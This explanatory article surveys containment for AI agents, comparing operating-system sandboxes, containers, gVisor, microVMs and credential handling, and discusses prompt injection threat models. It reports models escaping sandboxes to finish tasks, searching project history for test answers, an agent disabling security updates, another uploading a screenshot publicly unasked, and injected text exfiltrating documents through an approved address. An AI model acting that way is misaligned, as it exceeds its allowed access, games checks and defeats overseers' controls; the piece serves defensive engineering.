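# Sandboxes, secrets vaults and disposable virtual machines for AI agents: what containment can and cannot guarantee

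## Background: what it means to contain an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model coupled to a program called a harness. On its own, the model only produces text. The harness gives it input, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. Over many rounds, the two together can edit files, search the web, send email or operate a company's software. Containment means limiting what an agent can do, including which files it can open, which computers it can contact, and which passwords and keys it can use.

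Most methods for containing AI agents are older than language models. Web browsers and phones run pages and apps in sandboxes, environments that restrict which files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Cloud companies run their customers' software in virtual machines, simulated computers that share one physical machine. An agent is an unusual program to confine in these ways because its developers cannot list its actions in advance, and a sentence on a web page may be enough to redirect it.

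### One task through the agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a small job through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A developer asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness builds a longer prompt around that request, adding general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the sandbox and of when to ask permission, and the name of the current folder. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request to use a tool, in this case to run a command that prints the README. The harness runs the command on the developer's machine, adds the output to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. A later reply may contain the command that writes the diagram into the file. The loop ends when the model replies with a message instead of a tool request, which can take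 hundreds of tool calls.

A coding agent can access files from its first command. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, coding agents run with the same permissions as the person using them, so a command that can print the README can also print the private keys in the developer's home folder. The agent also uses the network from the start, because the model usually runs on a remote server and the harness sends it whatever the commands print. Installing a package or reading online documentation opens further connections. The harness normally needs a credential to call the model, project folders often hold others in settings files, and publishing the finished change requires one more. An agent that can read a key and contact any address on the internet can leak the key.

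The model does not execute commands itself. According to OpenAI's developer documentation page *Local shell*, OpenAI's servers return only the text of a command, and the developer's own software, the harness, executes it. (OpenAI can also run the tools on its own servers, which changes whose machine is at risk.) This makes the harness an obvious place for checks. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) goes further and calls the harness the security boundary when nobody reviews each step.

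Checks in the harness have gaps, though. The harness can inspect a command before it starts, but NVIDIA points out that once the command launches another program, the harness cannot monitor or control that program. Codex has a different gap, because its sandbox covers only its own command-line tool. Bolin notes that tools users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

Limits that apply to every program have to be enforced in the operating system. Its core, the kernel, controls access to files, memory and the network. A program gets this access through a system call, a request in a fixed format that the kernel can grant or refuse. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that on Unix-like systems almost every attempt to read stored data goes through one such call. A rule applied there therefore binds a program no matter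 what launched it. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses the processor's help to give each one its own kernel and to isolate it from other virtual machines and from the host, the physical machine they run on.

These mechanisms go with the design rule of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires. In an example from Pirch and colleagues, a weather tool has no need to read private email. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand apply the same rule throughout their *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

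### Containment and the shaping of behaviour

*How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer, Anthropic, splits the risk of an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. The second factor is the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with the access it has. Containment is meant to limit the blast radius, while training, written instructions and filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs are meant to make failure less likely. An agent with read-only access to a database cannot delete a record, even if it completely misunderstands its task.

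Anthropic reports that better training has made failures rarer, while the blast radius has grown as companies give agents more access. A year earlier, Anthropic would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service; it now grants that access routinely.

Shaping behaviour can be very effective. On one test, hostile instructions succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts. The rate rose to about 5–6% when attackers could adapt and try 100 times, and an attacker on the internet can usually try again. Newer models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on another test, compared with 5.5% for the preceding model, and no successes in 129 browser scenarios with added safeguards. These figures measure how often particular attacks succeed, and they don't limit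 what a successful attack can do.

Written rules also make an agent less likely to reach outside its sandbox. Anthropic's Siren test gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and left something useful outside. Recent models reached or looked outside in 21–32% of runs, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026). When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less. The scenarios were designed to tempt the models, so these rates do not estimate everyday behaviour. In its documentation for managed agents, Anthropic explicitly states that model behaviour is not a security control, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

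Human approval is another way to lower the likelihood of harm, but it becomes less effective with repeated use. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

Even so, containment is not sufficient by itself. In July 2026, Anthropic reported incidents from its own testing. It concluded from them in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. If an engineer sets up a boundary wrongly, it does not limit what the agent can do, and the only remaining safeguard is the model's own restraint.

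### Threat models: who could cause harm, and to whom

A threat model describes who might cause harm, how they might do it, and what needs protecting. Anthropic distinguishes misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside.

A user may be careless or malicious, and what needs protecting depends on where the agent runs. On a user's own laptop, a destructive command that the user did not understand mostly endangers the user's own files. On a hosted service, users' commands run on the provider's hardware beside those of other customers, so the provider has to protect the host and keep each customer's data from the others. This was the main concern when Anthropic added code execution to its chat service. Inside an organisation, the malicious user may be an employee. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and has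 broad permission to write files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. Narrower write access would have protected the logs without anyone having to judge the insider's motives.

A model may also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. The agencies give the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a system running, and which turns off security updates because they require restarts. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test. More capable models make fewer obvious mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions, including ways that nobody thought to forbid.

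Such cases put the user's data and the host at risk, and an agent that can attack computers may also harm third parties who have no connection with it. ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests* describes three tests in which Claude's task was to break into a machine on a fictional network. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the environment did not match that description. In a separate case that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed sandbox.

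An outside attacker has two main routes. One is to exploit a flaw in the harness, the network filter or the operating system. Maintainers can fix such flaws once they know about them. The other is prompt injection, in which text, often hidden in a file or web page, makes an agent follow the attacker's instructions. The immediate targets are the user's data and credentials, followed by the host and anyone the agent can contact in the user's name.

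### Prompt injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C explains prompt injection using the example of a recruiter's tool that gives a model an instruction to score a CV, followed by the CV itself. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter regards that line as data, but the model predicts what comes next from a single run of text, with no built-in division between instructions and data.

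David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the typed text through a separate channel that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no equivalent channel, and he thinks there may never be one. He prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a trusted component that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. On this view, designers should assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has, and should limit what those tools can do with safeguards that do not depend on the model.

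Filters that search for suspicious phrases offer limited help, because an attacker can keep rephrasing an instruction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes a variant, demonstrated by researchers, that gives the agent no instructions and plants false facts for it to act on.

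*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports the results of a public competition in which the security company Gray Swan tested 13 leading models. An attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and concealed it from the user. In three weeks, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for the most resistant model to 8.5% for the least. Several of the models are now out of date, so the rates are too. But designers who limit an agent's tools assume that some injection will succeed, so their reasoning does not depend on these rates.

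### What counts as a guarantee

A containment guarantee is a statement of the form "as long as the trusted computing base *T* works as specified, no adversary with powers *A* can violate property *P*." The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

For example, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine and leaves the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store. Therefore, as long as the processor, the hypervisor and the host's software work correctly, no code inside the virtual machine can read those credentials, even if it controls that machine's kernel. Here *P* is the secrecy of the credentials, and *A* is anyone who controls everything inside the virtual machine, whether user, model or attacker. Critics can test this claim by looking for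 a flaw in the hypervisor or a way the host might release a credential.

The statement is also narrow and easy to read too broadly. It does not cover a password in a document the user has shared with the agent, or misuse of the temporary access token that the virtual machine receives. An outside report about Cowork's network filter showed Anthropic the difference between what a safeguard guarantees and what users need. The filter allowed traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. Hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The filter worked as designed, but users also needed it to keep their documents from reaching an attacker through an approved address.

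The adversary should be defined just as precisely. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the agent's source code and default settings and can plant files, websites or add-on tools for the agent to use, but has no direct access to the host or its hardware. They treat the model as wholly untrusted because an attacker may be able to make it produce any output. A boundary that holds under that assumption does not depend on how well the model was trained.

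A smaller trusted computing base is generally better, because a failure in any part of it can break the guarantee. It also helps if those parts are old and well scrutinized. Across Anthropic's products, the widely used hypervisors and system-call filters proved dependable, and the component that failed was a network filter the company had written itself.

"This product stops prompt injection" is an empty guarantee. It does not specify the attacker, the number of attempts or the components that have to work, so nobody could say what would refute it. David C tells buyers to beware of such claims. A good test score does not supply the missing details. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that, in Cisco's study of 15 models, hostile prompts succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of single exchanges and 24.7% of longer conversations.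 The ranking of the models also changed between the two conditions, so a buyer who chose by the single-exchange score could have picked the wrong model.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Design documents are the most common evidence about containment. They record what engineers intended and are essential for working out *P*, *A* and *T*, but the running product may behave differently. Help Net Security describes a case where Google's command-line agent ran a command without enforcing a restriction the operator had configured.

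A mathematical proof is much stronger within its scope. It shows that the property follows from the stated assumptions, for every input and attack those assumptions cover. It gives no protection if the processor does not work as assumed or if the wrong property was proved.

A single escape, in a test or a real incident, disproves the claim that nothing can escape from that version of a system in that configuration, but no number of failed attempts can prove the claim. Failed attempts show only that those attackers did not escape with the time, tools and skill they had, and a more capable model may later find a route they missed. Surviving heavy attack for a long time is still a reason for confidence, and a better one than passing a brief test.

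An agent's popularity is a poor measure of its security. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that first appeared in November 2025, had passed 360,000 stars, or users' bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Pirch and colleagues note that in the same period it accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities, 5 of them critical and 41 of high severity. OpenClaw's popularity may well have drawn the researchers who found those flaws, so the count is a poor basis for comparing it with lesser-known agents.

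## Process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines: what each design enforces

Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines differ in which component handles a program's system calls and how much of the host that component exposes. To compare them, suppose a coding agent runs a shell command to print the private key in the user's home folder, either because a prompt injection misled it or because it searched too widely. Anyone who has that key can log in to the user's servers.

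Without containment, the command succeeds. The kernel checks only whether the account that started the program may open the file, and the harness started it under the user's own account.

### Operating-system sandboxes

In an operating-system sandbox, the command still runs as an ordinary process on the host, but the kernel also checks its requests against a policy that the harness supplied. Every program the command starts inherits that policy.

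On macOS, Claude Code uses Seatbelt. Claude Code writes a profile of allowed and denied paths, and the kernel applies it to each system call. If the profile denies the home folder, the command typically fails with "Operation not permitted", according to *Secure agent setup*, a guide from the open-source project Apache Magpie. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which starts the command in its own namespace, a private view of part of the system. Here, the namespace contains the folder tree without the denied folder, so the command cannot find the key.

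Linux also has Landlock, which limits the parts of the folder tree a process can open, and seccomp, which blocks chosen system calls. Seccomp alone could not protect the key, because it can stop a process from opening any files but cannot read the file name in a request. Codex once combined the two on Linux, using Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block network connections (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). In its current documentation page, *Sandbox*, OpenAI tells Linux users to install bubblewrap.

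The kernel refuses the read only if the policy forbids it, and the default policies of Claude Code and Codex both allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox in Claude Code is off until the user turns it on. Once on, it limits where commands can write, but they can still read the entire computer. The product has no built-in list of credential files to hide, so the user has to name the key or the folder that holds it. The Codex sandbox is on by default, but its default mode also allows commands to read files almost anywhere, although users can deny particular paths.

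Under these defaults, the network rules do most to protect the key. Codex gives commands no internet access unless the user asks for it, and Claude Code starts with an empty list of allowed destinations. The command can read the key but cannot send it directly to an attacker. But the key still leaves the machine, because the harness includes the command's output in its next message to the model. Anthropic warns that isolation does not change what a session sends to the model's provider.

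Denying sandboxed commands access to the key file may still leave another way to read it. Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but the built-in Read tool runs outside it. According to University of Vermont guidance on Claude Code, the kernel enforces the sandbox's limits on shell commands, while Claude Code itself enforces permission rules on the Read tool. If a user blocks access to the key only in the sandbox settings, the Read tool can still read it. A permission rule against reading the file blocks both routes, because Claude Code copies such rules into the sandbox's policy.

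For compatibility, Claude Code also lets some commands run outside the sandbox. When a command fails inside it, Claude may ask to rerun the command outside, and if the user has turned off permission prompts, the command reruns without asking. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. Administrators can disable both behaviors if they know about them.

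Windows has no ready equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why the company rejected the existing tools. AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, suits apps that can list in advance what they need, but a coding agent runs whatever tools the job requires. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine, offers much stronger isolation, but it would have separated the agent from the user's project and tools, and Windows Home does not include it.

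The finished design runs commands under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall cuts one of them off from the network. By default, Windows stops one account from reading another's home folder, which would have helped to hide the key. But OpenAI wanted commands in the sandbox to read whatever the user can read, so that developers' tools would keep working. Its setup program therefore gives up some secrecy by granting the new accounts read access to common locations, including the real user's home folder. Only writes face an extra check.

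If the policy does deny access to the key, an attacker has to find a gap in the policy or a flaw in the host's kernel. Sandboxed commands make their system calls directly to that kernel. gVisor's developers, who offer a competing design, describe such a program as one system call away from compromising the host. A flaw in how the kernel handles a permitted call could let an attacker defeat the mechanism that enforces the policy.

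### Containers

A container combines namespaces with limits on processor time and memory, and usually a seccomp filter. Its folder tree comes from a prepared image and doesn't include the user's home folder unless whoever starts the container mounts it, which makes the host folder available inside. Without that mount, when the agent's command tries to read the key, the host's kernel looks for the file in the container's tree and doesn't find it.

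Containers use the same kernel feature as bubblewrap. Claude Code's sandbox starts with the whole disk readable and the user removes access, whereas a container starts with nothing from the host and the operator adds what it needs. Forgetting a setting therefore exposes the key in Claude Code's sandbox, while a container exposes it only if the operator adds it by mistake. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* warns operators against mounting the folders that hold login keys and cloud credentials, and notes that even a read-only project folder often contains passwords in settings files. Mounting the socket that programs use to control Docker, the most common container software, is worse because it effectively gives the container access to the host.

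A container's programs share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let them escape the container. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2020) describes the seccomp filter, which restricts the system calls a program can make, as a container's most important security boundary. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, but a typical Ubuntu Linux installation needs 224. A filter that allows all the calls ordinary software needs leaves much of the kernel exposed, and tightening it enough to be safe breaks that software. Docker's default filter blocks only about 44 calls.

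Choosing which system calls to forbid is harder for an agent than for a single known program. A company that packages one web server can measure which calls it uses and forbid the rest. An agent may install a compiler in one session and a database in the next, so nobody knows beforehand which calls it will need.

### gVisor's second kernel

gVisor avoids the choice by answering the system calls itself. Its central component, the Sentry, is a partial rewrite of the Linux kernel that runs as an ordinary program. When the agent's command asks to open the key, gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can act on it and passes it to the Sentry.

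In the basic design, the Sentry cannot open files on the host, so it forwards the request to the Gofer, a separate process that manages the container's files. The Gofer supplies only files that the operator mapped into the container, so it has no key to return, and the command receives an error. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, the Sentry never passes an application's system call directly to the host. It makes a limited set of its own calls, such as those for timers and for reading files it already has open.

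An attacker therefore needs two flaws, one that gives control of the Sentry and another that breaks the host's kernel through the few system calls the Sentry can still make. The two kernels share no code, so a single bug is unlikely to work against both. gVisor's developers also wrote the Sentry in Go, which rules out many of the memory errors behind exploits of kernels written in C.

The design does not protect against misconfiguration. gVisor's convenience command for quick trials gives the sandbox read-only access to the host's entire disk, so an agent started that way could read the key without attacking anything. gVisor also relies on other layers to stop some attacks, including attacks that exploit flaws in the software that launches containers, and side-channel attacks, in which a program infers secrets from the timing or other physical effects of a shared processor.

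Anthropic's deployment guide puts gVisor's slowdown at almost nothing for pure calculation, about twofold for simple system calls, and as much as 10 to 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files. Coding agents can see the larger slowdowns because software development involves many small files. Programs also cannot use any kernel feature that the Sentry lacks, though this matters less than it once did. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran OpenClaw and two other personal agents inside gVisor, together with web browsers and a full copy of Docker. One agent ran as root, the administrator account with full control of a system, but root in the sandbox has no such powers on the host.

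### Virtual machines, large and small

In a virtual machine, the agent's command makes its system call to the machine's own complete Linux kernel, called the guest kernel. The guest kernel searches its virtual disk, which does not contain the key, and the request never reaches the host's file system. Even an attacker who takes over the guest kernel cannot ask for the key by name, because the virtual disk only lets the guest read and write numbered blocks of the disk that the host assigned to it.

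That last property was a deliberate choice in Firecracker, the program that Amazon Web Services wrote to run microVMs for Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand. Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared folders, which would have been more convenient, because file systems are large and complicated, and each line of code that a guest can reach is a possible weakness.

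Firecracker simulates only a network card, a disk, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. QEMU, the general-purpose program it replaced, simulates more than 40 devices and has over 1.4 million lines of code, compared with about 50,000 for Firecracker. A Firecracker microVM starts running its application in under 125 milliseconds, while an ordinary virtual machine typically takes seconds to start. The microVM needs less than 5 MB of memory beyond what the application uses.

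To reach the key, an attacker inside a Firecracker virtual machine would first have to exploit either Firecracker itself or KVM, the part of the host's Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. An attacker who took control of Firecracker would still need a flaw in the host's kernel, because a wrapper called the jailer confines Firecracker to an almost empty folder and 24 system calls. The host's kernel therefore remains in the trusted computing base even though the agent has its own kernel. KVM adds about 120,000 lines of code, and Firecracker also relies on Linux to schedule processes and manage memory.

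A full virtual machine blocks the read in the same way, but it usually includes more simulated hardware, and some of the surrounding software may run without a jail of its own. Readers therefore can't judge the strength of the boundary from the words "virtual machine" on a product page. gVisor's documentation calls virtual machines the gold standard of isolation but disputes that using virtualization hardware is enough to make a system more secure. Anthropic's guide gives gVisor and virtual machines the same top rating, provided they are set up correctly. Both run programs on a shared processor, so operators have to deal with side channels separately. Amazon, for example, turns off a feature that lets two programs use one processor core at the same time. Ordinary virtual machines also leave the guest open to whoever controls the host, a problem that confidential virtual machines address.

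### The product range in late 2026

The table summarizes the designs. The start-up and memory figures for microVMs are Firecracker's own and do not carry over to other products.

| Design | What stops the read | Host kernel shared? | Trusted computing base | Start-up and memory | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Host kernel, if the policy denies the path | Yes | Host kernel, policy, harness | Starts with the command; very low overhead | Codex, Claude Code |
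| Container | Host kernel, using a separate folder tree | Yes | Host kernel, container software, list of mounts | Low overhead; no second kernel | Dev containers, custom Docker images |
| gVisor | Sentry and Gofer | Not directly | Sentry, Gofer, host kernel | No guest Linux to boot; takes memory as needed | claude.ai code execution, Modal |
| MicroVM | Absence of the file from the virtual disk | No | Processor, hypervisor, small device simulator, host kernel | Under 125 ms; under 5 MB extra | AWS Lambda, E2B, Docker Sandboxes, Podman with krun |
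| Full VM | Absence of the file from the virtual disk | No | Processor, hypervisor, larger device simulator, host system | Typically seconds; memory reserved in advance | Claude Cowork's local sessions, Windows Sandbox |

Coding tools on a developer's own machine mostly use operating-system sandboxes, because these start immediately and leave the developer's tools in place. Docker Sandboxes provides stronger isolation on a laptop by running agents in microVMs, and it supports eight agents, including Claude Code and Codex. Docker's *The Untrusted Autonomous Workload* (2026) explains that coding agents often build and run containers, so they need Docker, but giving a container control of the host's Docker undermines that container's isolation. Each sandbox therefore has its own kernel and its own copy of Docker, and the agent can be root inside it and install any software.

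MicroVM isolation seems to add little time to long tasks. In Docker's trial, building one website took 1 minute 45 seconds on the host and 1 minute 29 seconds in the microVM, a difference within normal variation. The trial covered one project on one machine, and the time needed to create a sandbox would matter more to someone who starts dozens each minute.

Cloud services use the stronger designs because they run code from unrelated customers side by side. Modal uses gVisor, E2B rents out Firecracker microVMs, and Northflank uses Kata Containers, which lets a virtual machine be operated like a container. Claude Code's cloud sessions run in virtual machines that Anthropic manages. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends that developers who provide their own environments use isolated machines, such as VMs, and separate environments for users who must not share data.

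Organisations can also assemble their own sandbox. Fedora Magazine describes running coding agents with Podman, an alternative to Docker, and krun, an add-on that starts each container as a microVM in hundreds of milliseconds. It cautions that this is "not a bulletproof boundary" and recommends a full or cloud VM for potentially dangerous software. Anthropic publishes its sandbox runtime as a separate package, which can run all of Claude Code, including the Read tool, inside a Seatbelt or bubblewrap sandbox.

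Many sandboxes are now available for AI agents. *Sandboxing and AI* (akingscote, 2026), a security engineer's survey, covers offerings from Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cloudflare, a Kubernetes project for agents, and smaller products such as Daytona, Blaxel and nono. They are hard to compare because, as Willison (2026) complains, makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly enough for buyers to judge how far to trust them. Even a well-documented product can be used in the wrong setting. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Codex mode for use inside an outer container or microVM. Codex enforces no limits of its own in this mode, so nothing confines the agent if the outer layer is missing.

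### Anthropic's three patterns

Anthropic has used three of these designs in its own products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The user's private key is on another computer, so the agent cannot reach it. The container protects Anthropic's systems and other customers. Anthropic describes the possible damage as minimal, but says the usefulness is also limited because the agent has no access to the user's files and no workspace that lasts beyond the session.

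Claude Code needs the user's files, so it runs on the user's machine. Its users are mostly developers who can read a shell command and judge whether it is safe. Anthropic relied on that skill at launch, letting Claude Code read freely but requiring it to ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to the permission prompts. Anthropic then added the operating-system sandbox, which reduced the number of prompts by 84%. This reduction makes Claude Code more convenient to use. It may also improve safety if people read the remaining prompts more carefully, but Anthropic gives no measurement of that effect.

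Claude Cowork serves office workers, who cannot be expected to evaluate a shell command. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that does not depend on the user's judgement, and chose a full virtual machine on the user's desktop. The virtual machine can access only two parts of the host's disk, the folder the user selects and Claude's settings folder. A command run inside it cannot read a private key stored elsewhere on the disk, even if the user approves the command.

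Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* is an outside analysis of the virtual machine's disk image and log files. It found 4 processor cores, 4 GB of memory, an administrator-level service, no firewall rules and no custom restrictions inside the VM. Pluto Security concluded that the VM boundary provides nearly all the containment. Anthropic likewise says it kept protections inside the VM minimal because it relies on the outer layers for the rest.

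The shared folder is the deliberate gap in the boundary. Anthropic lets users or administrators choose whether the agent can only read it, read and write to it, or write but not delete. Anthropic also had to handle symbolic links, which are small files that redirect a program to another location. If the software checks only the link's own path before following it, a link inside the approved folder can lead to a private key outside. The software has to follow the link first and then check where it ends.

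### Why the agent loop left the virtual machine

The first version of Cowork ran everything inside the virtual machine, including the harness, so no component outside the machine had the authority to exempt a command from containment. This was a security advantage over Claude Code, where a process outside the sandbox decides whether each command runs in the sandbox. A tired user or a persuasive prompt injection can lead that process to run a command outside it.

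The design was fragile because the agent could not start if the virtual machine failed to start, which left users with a frozen product and no explanation of the error. Anthropic moved the agent loop to the host and kept code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can still answer and help find the fault if the machine fails. Anthropic also moved local tool servers, which are add-on programs that give an agent extra abilities, out of the virtual machine because they were hard to audit there and some had to reach other programs on the host.

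Anthropic judges the effect on security to be minimal because the virtual machine still restricts all the code that the agent runs. That is right for shell commands, since the private key is still not in the virtual machine. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the agent's own file reads and writes now take place directly on the user's device, where a permission system in the application restricts them to connected folders. If the agent tries to read the key this way, the application has to refuse, whereas previously the file was absent. The application is therefore now part of the trusted computing base for the key. In Anthropic's experience, its own newly written components fail more often than established hypervisors, so this is a real drawback, though perhaps an acceptable one for a product that works.

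By October 2026, the arrangement had changed again, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*. Sessions ran in the cloud by default, with the agent loop back inside a boundary, sharing a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers with the code. Local execution remained only for existing desktop deployments. A cloud session that needs a file from the user's computer requests it through the desktop app, which supplies files only from folders the user has connected. If the app is offline, the session cannot reach the computer. A crash in the sandbox no longer involves the user's machine, but any local file the agent opens is processed on Anthropic's servers.

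### Isolation hides the agent from security software

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to watch running programs for signs of an intrusion. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they asked why their EDR could not monitor Cowork's activity. The virtual machine that confines Claude appears on the host as a single process, and the same boundary prevents the EDR from inspecting the files and programs inside it.

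Stronger isolation makes an agent harder to monitor from the host, because it hides the agent's activity as well as the host's. A command in an operating-system sandbox is still a normal process on the host, so monitoring software can observe it. gVisor keeps its own process list, so processes inside it do not appear in a listing on the host. Containers inside a Docker Sandbox are likewise missing from the host's list of containers.

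Anthropic first let administrators collect event logs after the fact, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, the interface through which large customers review how their staff use Claude. By October, the Compliance API recorded this activity, but EDR still could not monitor activity inside the local virtual machine, and cloud sessions run on Anthropic's servers rather than the customer's computers.

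Customers therefore have to rely on the vendor's records. These may be detailed, but they contain only what the vendor chose to log, so a company cannot use them to check the vendor's software as it could with an independent tool. Monitoring from the isolating layer is a partial solution. In gVisor, for example, the Sentry handles every system call and can report suspicious ones. akingscote prefers to combine gVisor with monitoring throughout the surrounding system, and expects the hard part to become analysing millions of early signals quickly enough to act on them. This approach suits a company that runs its own servers but does little for customers of a sealed desktop product.

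### What destroying the environment removes

Many of these products create an environment for one session and destroy it afterwards. This removes whatever the agent left inside, including programs installed to survive a restart, passwords in temporary files, half-finished downloads and altered settings. An attacker who took control during one task has to do so again in the next. Disposal also stops one task from contaminating another. Cowork's cloud sandboxes, for instance, do not share state and hold only temporary access tokens that expire within hours.

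A short start-up time makes this practical, but a fast microVM is not necessarily a disposable one. Lambda used Firecracker for years while reusing each microVM for many calls to the same customer's function. Agache and colleagues illustrate this with a short program that adds one to a counter at each call. The count keeps rising because the memory survives between calls. Lambda recycled each environment after at most 12 hours. Reuse is a sensible way to save resources when running a customer's own function, but with an agent that reads untrusted web pages, it would let one poisoned task affect the next. A buyer therefore needs to ask when each environment is destroyed, as well as how it is isolated.

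Deleting the microVM also does not remove anything the operator keeps on purpose, most importantly the shared project folder. Docker Sandboxes gives the agent the same files that the developer uses on the host, and changes appear on both sides immediately. Some project files run automatically during ordinary work, including scripts that start when a developer saves a version or builds the program. If an agent alters one of these scripts, it can later run on the host with the developer's full privileges, even though the microVM is gone and the hypervisor never failed.

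Several tools reduce this risk. Claude Code's sandbox denies writes to many files that run automatically, even inside the project folder. The separate sandbox runtime does the same, but on Linux it lists the files to protect only at launch, so it does not cover a project that the agent downloads during the session. Docker can give the agent a separate branch of the project, which the developer reviews before merging. An overlay file system stores the agent's changes in a separate layer until somebody accepts or discards them. All of these leave some reviewing to a person, and Docker notes that the usual comparison of changes does not show one class of automatic scripts.

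The agent's memory poses a similar problem. Many agents keep notes, instructions and settings between sessions so that the user does not have to repeat them. If a prompt injection gets into one of those files, the harness loads it again at each start, even in a fresh environment. Anthropic expects the share of such lasting material to grow. Fedora Magazine's microVM discards its system after each run but keeps Claude's credentials and configuration in a volume that it attaches to the next machine. This saves the user from logging in again, but it would also preserve a malicious instruction stored there.

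Disposal also does not reverse an agent's actions on other systems. Deleted database records, sent emails and published code remain as the agent left them, and data that has reached an outside server stays there. In a harmless case, Perot and Chen asked OpenClaw, in its gVisor sandbox, for a screenshot of a web page. The chat window could not display the picture, so the agent, without being asked, uploaded it to a temporary public image-hosting service and replied with the link. The sandbox allowed the upload because the agent had internet access. If the picture had shown a private document, deleting the container afterwards would not have removed it from the image host.

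## Secrets vaults and network gateways: what each design enforces

The credentials an agent can use and the network addresses it can contact determine what it can do outside its sandbox. For example, a coding agent that has finished a change needs a valid token, a string that works like a password for programs, to publish it on GitHub. The operator can supply that token in several ways, which differ in who can read it, how long it works and what it permits.

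### Four ways to supply a credential

The simplest way to give an agent a token is an environment variable, a named value that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to any program it launches. Every command the agent runs can therefore print the token. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for its OpenShell sandbox, sets the user's GitHub token as an environment variable inside the sandbox. The user then pastes the token into the conversation with Claude Code, so the model's provider also receives it. The tutorial ends by referring readers to instructions for injecting credentials automatically.

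*Back to the Future*, a post by identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains why fixed keys are risky. A fixed key does not prove who is using it, so anyone with a copy can use it, and it often gives access to everything a service offers. People also leave these keys unprotected in settings files, notes and logs.

A secrets vault keeps keys in one protected store and releases them according to a policy. The operator can replace a key in one place and no longer needs copies in settings files. But if the vault gives the key to the agent, the agent can print it or send it elsewhere, just as it could if the key were in an environment variable. Vault software can also have security flaws.

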